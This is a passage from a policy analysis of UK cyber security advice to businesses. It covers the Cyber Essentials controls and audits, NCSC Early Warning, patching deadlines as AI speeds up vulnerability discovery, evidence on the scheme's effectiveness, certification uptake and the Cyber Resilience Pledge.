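- **Secure configuration.** It removes accounts and software that nobody uses and changes any password that is easy to guess.
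- **Security updates.** It uses only software that the supplier still supports, and installs fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of their release.
- **User access control.** It closes leavers' accounts and gives administrators a separate account for administrative work. It uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) wherever that is available, and always for cloud services.
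- **Malware protection.** It runs anti-malware software or allows only approved programs.

Backups are missing from this list. The ministers named "missing backups" among the simple weaknesses behind most successful attacks, then in the next sentence recommended Cyber Essentials as protection against the most common attacks. The NCSC writes that backing up data is "not a technical requirement" of the scheme, though it highly recommends it. A firm can therefore hold a valid certificate and still have no way to recover its files after a ransomware attack, even though most people would take the letter to mean that the certificate covers backups. The April 2026 version of Cyber Essentials gives the advice on backups more emphasis but still doesn't require them.

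The 14-day limit applies to flaws that the supplier calls critical or high risk, that score at least 7 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, or whose severity the supplier does not disclose. The NCSC considers a longer limit a serious risk and thinks a shorter one may be impractical. IASME's *Important Update* (2026), from the company that runs the scheme with the NCSC, announced that a firm would now fail automatically if it missed this deadline or left multi-factor authentication off a cloud service that offers it. This change made the marking stricter, although ITPro described it as a shorter patching window.

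The stricter marking applies to assessment accounts opened after 26 April. Any firm that opened an account before then, including any that responded to the ministers quickly enough, had six months to get certified under the previous, easier rules.

#### Self-assessment and Plus

At the basic level, a firm answers questions about its own systems, a director signs a declaration, and an outside assessor marks the answers. This process catches firms that report not meeting the rules, but is less likely to catch firms that are mistaken about their own systems, which can easily happen when a firm has no complete list of its laptops.

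Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit in which an assessor tests a random sample of devices. IASME found that a few firms had cheated, or at least misunderstood the requirement, by installing the updates the assessor asked for only on the sampled devices. When a firm fails, the assessor now rechecks the original devices and tests a new random sample. If half the firm's computers still lacked the updates, a new sample of five would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. A firm that fails again also loses its basic Cyber Essentials certificate.

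At both levels, the certificate reflects the state of a firm's systems on the day it is issued. From April the director must also acknowledge a duty to keep the controls in place afterwards, but doing so does not ensure that the firm will install updates.

The certificate may not cover everything, either. A firm can exclude part of its network if it justifies the exclusion and separates that part from the rest, though it can't exclude cloud services. The rules cover an outside contractor's account on the firm's systems but not the contractor's own laptop. They also exclude the custom-written parts of a website, which could well contain flaws that an AI model is good at finding.

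#### Cost and supply chains

The ministers wrote that for most businesses certification is "neither expensive nor difficult". One security company, fromIT, advertises it from £595, and in November the government announced a fund to take 75% off a new certificate for small and medium-sized firms. A firm with weak security will probably spend more on meeting the requirements than on the fee. It may have to replace computers that no longer get updates, and it must use multi-factor authentication on cloud services even if the provider charges extra.

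The request to "embed" Cyber Essentials in supply chains means requiring suppliers to hold the certificate. Many large companies and public bodies already do this, according to ITPro. A buyer with 500 suppliers can't inspect them all, but it can ask each for a certificate. IASME's changes make certificates easier to check. Buyers can now go online to read a fuller description of a certificate's scope and see which legal entities it covers, so they can tell whether it belongs to their supplier or only to a sister company.

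A supplier's certificate covers the security of the supplier's own computers, not of the software it sells. A customer can therefore require certificates from every supplier and still buy software with many vulnerabilities.

### Larger and smaller organisations

The ministers asked large organisations to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC recommends particularly for operators of essential services. While Cyber Essentials prescribes settings and deadlines, the Framework describes the results an organisation should achieve in managing risk, protecting its systems, detecting attacks and limiting the damage, and the organisation must show how it achieves them. This suits a hospital or a power company, where a fixed rule such as "install every serious update within 14 days" may be dangerous for some equipment. But the Framework takes far more judgement and staff time, so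 it is a poor choice for small businesses.

The NCSC launched the Cyber Action Toolkit for sole traders and small organisations in October 2025, as techUK's *New NCSC toolkit helps small businesses take first steps* (2025) reported. The owner answers a few questions and gets a free plan suited to the business. The plan has three layers of protection, beginning with quick improvements, according to the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *NCSC Cyber Action Toolkit*. The toolkit does not certify a business's security, so a customer who wants proof will still ask for Cyber Essentials.

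### Early Warning

The NCSC receives reports of millions of suspicious events every day from public, commercial and closed sources, including some that other services can't get. To join Early Warning, an organisation registers its domain names or static IP addresses, the fixed numbers that identify its internet connections. The NCSC then checks the reports for those names and addresses, as it explains in a description reposted by Bournemouth University.

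Suppose investigators obtain a list of computers that a criminal group controls, and one of the addresses on it belongs to a dental practice in Leeds. If the practice has registered that address, the NCSC can match it and tell the practice. Otherwise, the NCSC may hold the same information without anyone connecting it to the practice.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Updates Early Warning Threat Intelligence* lists three kinds of alert. An incident notification suggests someone has already broken in. A network abuse alert means one of the firm's machines may be taking part in malicious activity, for example as part of a network of hijacked computers. A vulnerability alert identifies a vulnerable or unnecessarily exposed service. Members can get the incident and abuse alerts daily and the vulnerability alerts weekly, according to *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks*.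 The Department for Education's *Early warning service* adds that alerts can cover passwords and other login details found in data breaches.

The service does not block anything, and it can report only what appears in the NCSC's data. An intruder who logs in with a genuine password may leave no sign there. Someone at the firm also has to read and understand the message. DSIT has had trouble with this when warning public bodies about their own vulnerabilities. Its service owner for vulnerability monitoring, Nick Woodcraft, told a conference that listing fifteen problems at once annoyed people, so his team began reporting them gradually. Infosecurity Magazine's *How DSIT Protects Thousands of UK Orgs from Cyber Vulnerabilities* reports that Woodcraft also found councils respond better to hearing that they could lose their website than to a technical description of the flaw.

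### A firm of fifty people

At an imaginary engineering company with 50 employees, staff working from home connect through a remote-access device at the edge of the office network. Nobody has updated the device for months. Several employees also use the same password at work and on shopping sites. Either weakness could let an attacker in.

Criminals favour such devices because they must be reachable from the internet to work. NHS England judged it highly likely that attackers would continue to exploit flaws in them before, or shortly after, the manufacturer disclosed them. The NCSC's *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, for example, warned of two flaws that attackers were already using.

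Suppose the manufacturer releases a fix for a critical flaw, and three days later an attacker starts looking for devices without it. If the company installs the fix the next day, the attacker has to find another way in. If it waits until day 13, it has complied with Cyber Essentials but has been exposed to this attacker for ten days. If it has no process for updating the device, as in this case, an honest application for Cyber Essentials would fail and somebody would have to fix the problem. Multi-factor authentication may not help, because some flaws let an attacker bypass the login.

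Updating the device does nothing about the reused passwords. When criminals steal a shopping site's passwords, they can try them on the company's accounts. A second login step stops most such attempts unless the attacker also tricks the employee into approving the login. It is also more dependable than relying on staff to choose unique passwords. Cyber Essentials applicants must support staff in doing that, but an assessor can't easily tell whether staff have done it. IASME's automatic failure for a missing second step covers cloud services, so an assessor may not notice if the remote-access device lacks one.

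| Measure | Against the unpatched device | Against the reused password |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt update | Stops the attack if the company installs it first | No effect |
| Multi-factor authentication | May have no effect | Usually stops the attack |
| Early Warning | May identify the vulnerable device or a later break-in | May report the leaked password |
| Separate administrator accounts | Limit what the attacker can do inside | Limit what the attacker can do inside |
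| Disconnected backup | Restores files but does not stop data theft | Restores files but does not stop data theft |
| Rehearsed plan and insurance | Shorten the disruption and cover some of the cost | Shorten the disruption and cover some of the cost |

Early Warning sends vulnerability alerts weekly, so one could arrive after an attack that begins on day 3. But an incident notification the next morning could still help, because an attacker who has just got in may not yet have found the customer files or locked anything.

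The ministers put the board first in their list. That is generally sensible, since this company got into trouble because nobody senior asked about updates. But the company should install the update and turn on the second login step before arranging a meeting.

### Are the same measures enough?

A patch removes a flaw whether a person or an AI model found it, and a second login step works the same way whoever stole the password. This is the best argument for the ministers' claim, and the NCSC's incident records have so far supported it, since they contain no new class of attack.

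The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, reached a similar view in April. The agency warned that it was no longer safe to assume that hostile actors would stay many months behind the best models. Even so, iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the directorate advised organisations to take the ordinary steps of checking their core controls, installing patches promptly and exposing fewer systems to attack.

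AISI's tests are weaker support for these steps than they seem, because they don't show that ordinary defences would have stopped Mythos. The simulated networks had no active defenders, but Cyber Essentials doesn't require a firm to have them either. Early Warning looks for some signs of an attack, but from outside the firm. A small business could get certified, join Early Warning, and still have nobody looking at its network when an attacker gets in.

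Cyber Essentials mainly makes it harder to break in, and AISI's tests skipped that stage. Some of its controls, especially prompt updates and separate administrator accounts, would also slow an intruder who was already inside, but the tests don't show by how much. For firms that can afford monitoring, the tests support it more strongly than they support certification.

#### Flaws with no patch

In October 2026, governments and companies were rushing to update because of two flaws in the programming language PHP. The NCSC warned of the flaws before the fixes, due on 21 October, were available. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was already seeing early attacks and updating its protections, which its technology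 chief called a stopgap.

A firm could have met every Cyber Essentials requirement that morning and still have been exposed, because the 14-day deadline for installing a fix starts only when the supplier releases it. Even after the release, automatic updates weren't always enough. The security company Wordfence warned that updates to WordPress, a popular website-building system, would not install the PHP fix, so website owners had to find out who maintained the software on their servers.

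The flaws forced some services offline and led to millions of hacking attempts, according to *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (2026). That number doesn't show how many sites attackers got into, but the episode is still the clearest example of basic measures not being enough. The most useful preparation was knowing which systems used PHP and having someone with the authority to switch them off. Both come under the ministers' request to boards, though few directors could have worked that out from the letter.

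#### Updates that come too late

AI has left firms with less time to patch and more patches to install, and the two changes make each other worse.

Suppose a firm's internet-facing systems need 12 serious updates a year, evenly spaced, and it installs each one 14 days after release, the last day Cyber Essentials allows. It then has a known, fixable flaw exposed to the internet for 168 days a year, or 46% of the time. If AI raises the number of updates to 36, one arrives about every ten days, so the firm always has such a flaw even though it meets every deadline. If it installed each of the 36 updates in two days, it would be exposed for 72 days, or about 20% of the year.

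Many firms can't simply work seven times faster. They have to test each update, find a time when they can interrupt the service, and keep someone available in case the update goes wrong. Daniel Bechenea of the company Pentest-Tools points out in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that suppliers working faster doesn't make their customers faster. The Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce (2026) wrote in a May briefing: "Vulnerabilities won't wait 14 days anymore, but many organisations still need them to."

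According to the same ITPro article, Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches found that attackers now get in through software flaws more often than through stolen passwords. The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn did not follow that pattern, so faster updates would have helped only some of those victims. A firm that neglects password security to focus on updates could end up no safer.

#### Systems that can't be updated

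Some equipment gets no patches because its supplier has stopped supporting it or no longer exists. Cyber Essentials requires firms to remove unsupported software from their devices or move it to a separate part of the network with no traffic to or from the internet.

This is sound advice but can be expensive. A factory machine may have another twenty years of use left when its control software is already obsolete. If the factory isolates the machine, the maintenance company may have to send an engineer instead of connecting remotely. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may also be unable to run modern security controls, so the factory may have no other way to protect the machine.

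Horne was not very sympathetic. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. That may be true of companies that put off replacing equipment to save money, but it is less fair to a small firm that bought a machine in good faith from a supplier that later stopped issuing updates.

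### What the NCSC has advised since

Defenders of the ministers' claim can reply that none of these problems needs a new kind of measure, because firms have always had to patch software, isolate old machines and plan for attacks that succeed. The NCSC's later advice largely supports this argument, but it is more demanding than the letter.

In its May guidance on the coming "patch wave", the NCSC told organisations to find everything they expose to the internet and update those systems first, then work inwards. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that it recommended automatic updates, particularly ones that don't interrupt the service. Where those aren't available, managers should plan for frequent updates and accept some disruption. Organisations should bring systems that no longer get updates back into support or, if they can't, replace them. Security Affairs'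 *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the NCSC makes exceptions to its update-by-default policy for safety-critical systems, because a bad update could injure someone.

The NCSC's recommended deadlines for updating internet-facing systems have also moved away from those in Cyber Essentials. The Stack reported in *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* that an earlier version of the NCSC's guidance gave five days for routine updates to these systems, a week for operating systems and applications, and two weeks for internal systems. By December 2026 the NCSC wanted internet-facing systems patched within hours, according to Adkins in *How quickly should you install security updates?*. A firm that updates its remote-access device on day 13 therefore still passes Cyber Essentials, but does so about two weeks later than the NCSC advises.

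There is a case for keeping the stricter deadline out of the certificate. If the NCSC included it, many small firms would fail or not apply, and they would lose the benefit of the other controls. But if it stays out, officials should tell certified firms plainly that 14 days is the minimum standard and not a safe target. Horne came close to saying this in November when he called Cyber Essentials a starting point for security rather than the end goal.

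The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which draws on later NCSC publications, lists five urgent steps for organisations: expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with old technology, strengthen access controls, and prepare for incidents. This list is better for an IT manager than the ministers' three requests. The NCSC has also recommended measures for organisations at higher risk, such as dedicated computers for administrators and active searches for intruders who haven't set off an alarm.

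Even the NCSC doesn't think customers can solve the problem by patching alone. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, argued on a podcast that "patch faster" would help organisations only to a point, and that they also needed to expose less and design their systems better, according to Risky Business' *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*. The NCSC's Annual Review, as summarised by techUK, concluded that finding and manually patching every flaw can't keep pace with discovery by machines. The NCSC wants suppliers to build products in which whole classes of flaw can't occur. Certification doesn't improve the software a business buys from others, but the ministers' measures are still worth taking while firms wait for such products.

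#### Using AI for defence

The Australian agency suggested that organisations consider using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems and protect them. The NCSC has been more cautious. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations to ask what they were trying to achieve, and to consider the security, legal and staffing risks, before using AI in this way. They would still need human experts, an accurate list of their equipment and a way to install patches.

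An AI model that finds flaws before release could be very valuable to a company that writes software, since its own programmers can fix them. It would help the engineering company with the neglected remote-access device much less. The device's manufacturer had already found the flaw and published a fix, and Early Warning might have identified the device for free, but nobody at the company was responsible for installing the update.

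## How well the steps work and how many firms take them

Kendall and Jarvis made only one claim about results, that organisations with Cyber Essentials are "significantly less likely to suffer a damaging cyber incident". This is probably true of certified firms, but a director deciding whether to apply needs to know how much safer the certificate would make their own firm, and the evidence on that is limited.

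### The insurance figure

Officials usually support the claim with the figure from the October 2025 letter, that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. A speaker for the UK government said in an October 2024 speech that the figure meant officials could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. DSIT's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, from February 2026, also treats the figure as proof.

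An earlier version of the figure has a clearer comparison group. According to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the NCSC found from 2022 data that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy, so differences in cover can't explain the gap. But officials have quoted both percentages without the number of policies or claims behind them. If certified firms made only a handful of claims, a few more or fewer would change the result a lot.

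The February press release also words the figure badly, because "92% fewer" claims by certified organisations could mean the total number rather than the rate. If one firm in twenty held a certificate and the certificate had no effect, certified firms would still make about 95% fewer claims than everyone else, because there are fewer of them. The 2024 speech said "less likely", which is presumably the intended meaning.

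Claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents, because some firms may not know they're insured. In the government's latest survey of businesses, 22% didn't know whether they had cyber insurance, even though interviewers spoke to the person most responsible for cyber security. A small firm that got its cover free with the certificate may be more likely to forget about it than one that chose and paid for a policy.

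### Careful firms and careless ones

The bigger problem is selection. Firms that take security seriously are more likely to get certified, and they would have had fewer incidents anyway.

Suppose careful firms have a 2% chance of a damaging incident each year and careless firms have a 10% chance. Of 1,000 certified firms, 900 are careful and 100 are careless. Of 1,000 uncertified firms, 100 are careful and 900 are careless. The uncertified group will have about 92 incidents a year (2 + 90). The number in the certified group depends on what the certificate does:

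| Effect of the certificate | Incidents among 1,000 certified firms | Incidents among 1,000 uncertified firms | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 92 | 70% |
| Halves every firm's risk | 14 | 92 | 85% |

A worthless certificate would appear to cut incidents by 70%, and one that halved the risk would appear to cut them by 85%.

Selection probably can't explain the whole 92% gap, though. For selection alone to produce it, careful firms would have to be at least 12.5 times less likely to claim than careless ones, because the gap can't be larger than the underlying difference between the two groups. In the example they are five times less likely to claim, so a 92% gap would mean that the certificate cut each firm's risk by about three-quarters. The example's numbers are invented and the real effect could be much smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

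### The official evaluation

The impact evaluation could have settled this, but it didn't measure how often firms were successfully attacked. Pye Tait, the consultants who carried it out, thought attacks were too infrequent and too often unreported to measure. Instead, in late 2023, they surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified, mostly about their opinions.

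Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the scheme's controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 88% said it had taught them how to reduce their risks. But uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own understanding. DSIT attributed this to overconfidence, which is plausible, but it means confidence is poor evidence of security in either group.

The holders also rated, out of 10, how far they would have put each control in place without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Taken at face value, these scores mean that certification changed very little, but people tend to overstate how well they would have done, and some of the interviews suggest a larger effect. One big employer had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and said nobody would have been monitoring them without Cyber Essentials.

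The two groups weren't closely matched either. Pye Tait reached the holders mainly through the companies that certify them, and only 6% of the uncertified organisations it telephoned took part.

One comparison in the evaluation appears unfavourable to the scheme. Earlier research by Britain Thinks found that 50% of certificate holders reported being targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. Certified firms probably notice more attacks, and firms that expect attacks may be keener to get certified, so the gap doesn't show that certification leads to attacks. The insurance figure favours the scheme but should be treated with the same caution.

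Technical studies avoid the problem of selection by testing the controls themselves. In 2015, Such and colleagues found that the controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. In their 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. These results show that the controls work against software flaws when a firm applies them properly, but not how many firms do so or how well the controls stop an employee from being tricked.

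The best evidence from actual firms may be a case described by the NCSC. A large wealth management company asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80%. Because the company asked all of them, the result depends less on which firms were keen to get certified. But the case has no comparison group, the company may have made other improvements at the same time, and the businesses had to pass the audited version of the scheme rather than the self-assessment most firms choose.

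All this evidence predates Mythos, so it may overstate how well the scheme's 14-day limit for updates now protects firms. Ministers also seem to have become less sure of the familiar measures. DSIT's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*, published in May, reports their warning that "traditional cyber protections alone are no longer enough".

### What firms were doing before the letter

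DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) came out two weeks after the letter, but its interviews with 2,112 businesses took place between August and December 2025. It therefore describes British firms before the ministers wrote to them. The survey leaves out sole traders.

| Share of businesses | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
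| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% | 43% |
| Have a board member responsible for cyber security | 29% | 37% | 52% | 68% | 31% |
| Have a continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% | 33% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% | 19% |
| Review the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 15% |
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% | 17% |
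| Had heard of the Cyber Governance Code | 14% | 18% | 32% | 51% | 16% |

The ministers wanted firms to have and rehearse a formal plan for responding to an incident, and 25% of businesses had one. The share was 21% among micro businesses, 57% among medium ones and 76% among large ones.

Large firms report more attacks partly because they have more people looking for them. The true rates are higher in every column because firms don't report the attacks they fail to notice.

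The 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and other famous companies prompted discussion, according to the survey's interviews, but had mixed effects on what firms did. The share of businesses with a responsible board member rose from 27% to 31%, after several years of decline. Among small businesses, however, the share that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a continuity plan covering cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. Months of news about empty shelves and idle factories did not lead more small firms to write a plan, so a letter seems unlikely to do so.

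### How many firms are certified

Organisations obtained 46,245 Cyber Essentials certificates between July 2025 and June 2026, 19.6% more than in the previous year, according to CyberSmart's analysis of the government's data in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* reports a higher total of 61,430, which counts organisations with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, once for that certificate and once for the basic one they must get first.

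The certificates equal about 0.8% of the UK's 5.5 million private businesses, or 3.3% of the 1.4 million that have employees. According to CyberSmart, 52% of large employers are certified, compared with 24% of medium ones, 7.4% of small ones and 1.4% of micro ones.

Even these shares are a little too high, because one company can hold several certificates and the total includes charities and public bodies, which CyberSmart doesn't count among the employers. In the Breaches Survey, 5% of businesses said they adhered to Cyber Essentials, but some may have meant they follow its rules without a certificate. The survey's figure for large businesses was 35%, well below CyberSmart's 52%.

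Enrolment in Early Warning rose 52%, faster than growth in certification. techUK reports that the NCSC matched more than 50 million events to the service's members over twelve months, and the service warned 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises.

### Looking for the letter's effect

If the letter persuaded many firms to get certified, the first sign should be a rise in new certificates from April 2026. The table excludes renewals, which made up 73% of the certificates issued from April to June, because those firms were already in the scheme. Growth is calculated from CyberSmart's figures.

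| Quarter | New certificates | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 3,037 | 40% |
| October to December 2025 | 2,907 | 19% |
| January to March 2026 | 3,271 | 30% |
| April to June 2026 | 3,187 | 29% |

The number of new certificates grew at almost the same rate in the quarter of the letter as in the quarter before. Growth was fastest in summer 2025, soon after the attacks on retailers, and slowest in the quarter when ministers wrote to the country's largest companies.

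An extra 1,000 firms would have raised the latest figure by nearly a third, a noticeable rise, but they would still be fewer than one in a thousand of Britain's employers. The letter asked every business leader to act, and probably very few got a new certificate in response before July.

The letter may have had a modest effect that the figures don't show. A firm with old computers might need months to prepare, so some firms that responded in April may have been certified after June. Some firms may also have hurried to apply before the marking became stricter in late April. That could have moved certificates from the spring quarter into the winter one and concealed a rise caused by the letter.

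The ministers can't take much credit for the annual increases either. The number of certificates had already grown by 19% in the year to March 2025, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, and growth of almost 20% a year later was only slightly faster. Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK's SMEs are breached* (2026) reports that the share of medium and large businesses saying they followed Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% by summer 2025. The rise in Early Warning enrolment covers a year that was more than half over when the ministers wrote.

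Other campaigns promoted the same steps. The government's "lock the door" advertisements for small businesses began in February 2026, and in May ministers invited leading companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge whose three commitments closely resemble the letter's requests. Even if the number of certificates had jumped in the spring, it would have been hard to tell which campaign had caused the rise.

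The letter may have had more influence on things that certificates don't measure, such as whether boards discussed cyber risk. The next Breaches Survey could show a change in these, but it would again be hard to separate the letter's effect from that of everything else that happened in 2026.

Past results suggest that government advice usually has a modest effect. Among businesses that remembered seeing any of the official guidance the survey asked about, 38% had changed something as a result and 46% had done nothing. When interviewers asked businesses, without suggesting answers, where they got their information, 27% mentioned an outside consultant or IT provider and 1% named the NCSC. A small firm may well be more likely to act on the letter if its IT company brings it up.

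### Why firms don't act

In the Breaches Survey, 72% of businesses said cyber security was a high priority for their senior management, but fewer than half as many had a board member responsible for it.

One obstacle is that most firms have never heard of Cyber Essentials. Another is that small businesses tend to think they are too small to be targets, a belief that Cyber Exchange's *NCSC launch National Cyber Resilience Campaign* says the government is trying to change. In the impact evaluation, organisations that had never been certified rated their concern about a successful attack in the next year at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for certificate holders.

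Businesses may have learned from their own experience not to worry about cyber attacks. Half of those that noticed an attack had experienced only phishing, and the median cost of a firm's most disruptive incident was £0. For micro and small businesses, only the worst 5% of cases cost £4,000 or more. Since 42% of micro businesses noticed an attack, roughly one in fifty micro businesses loses that much in a given year.

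Whether the certificate is worth the money for such a firm depends on how much those rare cases cost. Assured Cyber Protection gives the basic fee for a micro business as £330 plus VAT, and certificates last a year. If certification halved the risk of a serious incident, it would recover the fee alone only if such incidents cost more than about £31,000 on average. DSIT's February press release puts the average cost of a "significant" incident at £195,000, which would easily justify the fee, but that average may not apply to a firm with five employees. Surveys also measure extreme losses poorly, partly because firms destroyed by an attack can't respond.

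Money and skills are the other common obstacles. Howden's *Cyber attacks have cost UK businesses £44bn in the last five years* found that 26% of businesses blamed cost, 26% a lack of knowledge and 22% a lack of IT staff. Howden has a commercial interest as an insurance broker, but interviewees in the Breaches Survey described similar problems. A small health and social care business said it couldn't just find £18,000 for new computers. The owner of a micro business had asked their grandchildren for advice but found it too detailed. Only 3% of micro businesses had someone in an IT role looking after their cyber security.

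#### "Neither expensive nor difficult"

The fee is low, and an earlier evaluation found that certified firms generally agreed with the ministers that certification is affordable and easy to get. But these firms had chosen to apply, and such a survey would miss nearly all of the firms that found certification too expensive or difficult.

A better test is how much firms would have to change. In the Breaches Survey, 24% of businesses reported having controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers. For them, certification should be mostly paperwork. The other 76% lacked controls in at least one area or weren't sure they had them. Only 34% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, and 47% used any form of two-factor authentication. Firms that meet a demanding standard may still not be ready for Cyber Essentials. The impact evaluation included 53 organisations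 that held ISO 27001, an international security certificate, but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them met only some of the scheme's controls.

For many small offices the work may amount to changing some settings and replacing an old laptop, but for other firms it's a serious obstacle. One large manufacturer said in the survey that its machines rely on old software that wouldn't comply. "Not expensive" is fair for most firms if it refers to the fee, but the ministers had little evidence that certification is easy for most of the firms that don't yet have it.

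The government has since acted as if price matters, with a November fund to take 75% off certificates for smaller firms. The fund has £2.4 million, according to techUK. That would discount £330 certificates for about 9,700 micro businesses, or fewer than 1% of those with employees.

Pressure from customers may do more to get firms certified. In the impact evaluation, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. Infosecurity Magazine reports that no organisation certified in the latest year because a customer had asked, but CyberSmart thinks the form stopped offering that answer in 2024. About 29% of recent applicants still said that a contract, regulator, insurer or grant required the certificate, and another 40% wanted to give their customers confidence. In the Breaches Survey, only 3% of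 businesses required their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, but 26% of large businesses did, up from 10% a year earlier.

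## What government, regulators and industry did next

Kendall and Jarvis announced no new money or legal duties in their letter. Since then, the government has committed several hundred million pounds to cyber defence and AI security, mostly for public bodies, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is now close to becoming law. Most of the firms the ministers addressed have no more legal obligations than they had in April.

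### First reactions

Many of the first people to respond publicly had something to sell. The day after the letter, IT Security Guru published comments from four security companies, none of which questioned the threat. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point called it a wake-up call. Jamie Akhtar, who runs CyberSmart, was pleased to see ministers promoting Cyber Essentials, which his company is paid to help firms obtain. The trade body techUK was calmer. It wrote that the industry had for years expected AI to change cyber security, but that AI could now find vulnerabilities more quickly and widely. They may all be right, but their companies or members can gain customers when directors are worried, so their agreement adds little to the evidence.

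Critics are right that the advice was old, though the autumn attacks suggest it was good. In a December newsletter, DSIT (2025) was already crediting the ministers' October letters with a "positive industry impact". The complaint that the advice was voluntary is harder to answer, because a firm that had ignored it in October faced no penalty for ignoring it again in April.

### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

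A week after the letter, at the CYBERUK conference, Jarvis invited organisations to sign the public Cyber Resilience Pledge. The government announced that Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, had already written to the heads of more than 180 leading companies to encourage them to sign.

The pledge is more precise than the letter. According to the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge*, each signatory commits to three actions:

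1. Carry out everything in the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, and have all board members take the NCSC's training within three months and then every year.
2. Join Early Warning within one month.
3. Register within two months for a tool that checks suppliers' Cyber Essentials certificates, audit how many suppliers are covered, and take "a risk-based approach" to requiring the certificate.

The third action, "Require Cyber Essentials across supply chains", is weaker than its title suggests because the company can decide which suppliers are risky enough to need a certificate. None of the three actions requires signatories to hold Cyber Essentials themselves, although ministers had asked firms to do that in the letter. The government says the pledge formalises its October 2025 requests, so Mythos had little influence on the idea.

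Few large companies had signed when Kendall launched the pledge at 10 Downing Street on 7 July. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* counted 70 founding signatories, including Marks & Spencer and fewer than 14 others from Britain's 350 largest listed companies. Twenty of the 70 were major government suppliers, which the government had invited through a separate charter for 39 such companies, according to IT Pro's *UK's Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up*. DSIT did not answer when The Record asked whether signing affected their public contracts.

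Jamie MacColl of RUSI thought the turnout was low. He suggested that many big companies, which already hold certificates more demanding than Cyber Essentials, may see no point in another. This explains why a bank might not want the certificate for itself, but it is a poor reason not to check its suppliers, many of which have no certificate at all.

More organisations have signed the pledge since. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS, 2026), which took over cyber security policy from DSIT in July, reported more than 140 signatories in September. The latest official figure, published on 3 November in DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026), is over 230, or about one for every 6,000 British employers. The new signatories listed in the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026) include Tesco, BT and PwC, but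 also many small IT and security firms, for which a place on a government list is useful advertising.

The pledge could still affect many more firms than sign it. If 50 signatories each required the certificate from 200 suppliers that lacked it, they would create demand for 10,000 new certificates. Organisations obtained 46,245 basic certificates in the year to June, but only about 12,400 of these were new rather than renewals. Since November, signatories have also been able to refer groups of small suppliers for free certification. But no one enforces the pledge, so a company that signs it and does nothing risks only embarrassment.

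### The money

At CYBERUK, Jarvis also announced £90 million in funding over three years. The government's press release described it once as money for small and medium-sized businesses, and once as money for cyber resilience "including amongst" such businesses, to be spent through existing schemes. If small firms received all of it, it would come to about £21 a year for each British business with employees. In December the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* presented £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses, probably the same money, as support for new ransomware rules.

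Jarvis also asked AI companies to go beyond selling security products and help the government build systems that could find and fix flaws in critical networks on their own. He gave no terms or timetable. In the October Budget, the government put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of this kind.

The Budget provided £154 million for cyber defence in total. Besides Cyber Shield, it included £24 million for public services and £70 million for an NCSC centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The NCSC already scans for exposed systems and warns their owners. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the Budget does not explain how the new centre will differ. An ordinary firm will benefit if the centre finds a flaw in its systems and the firm acts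 on the warning.

### What the regulators asked for

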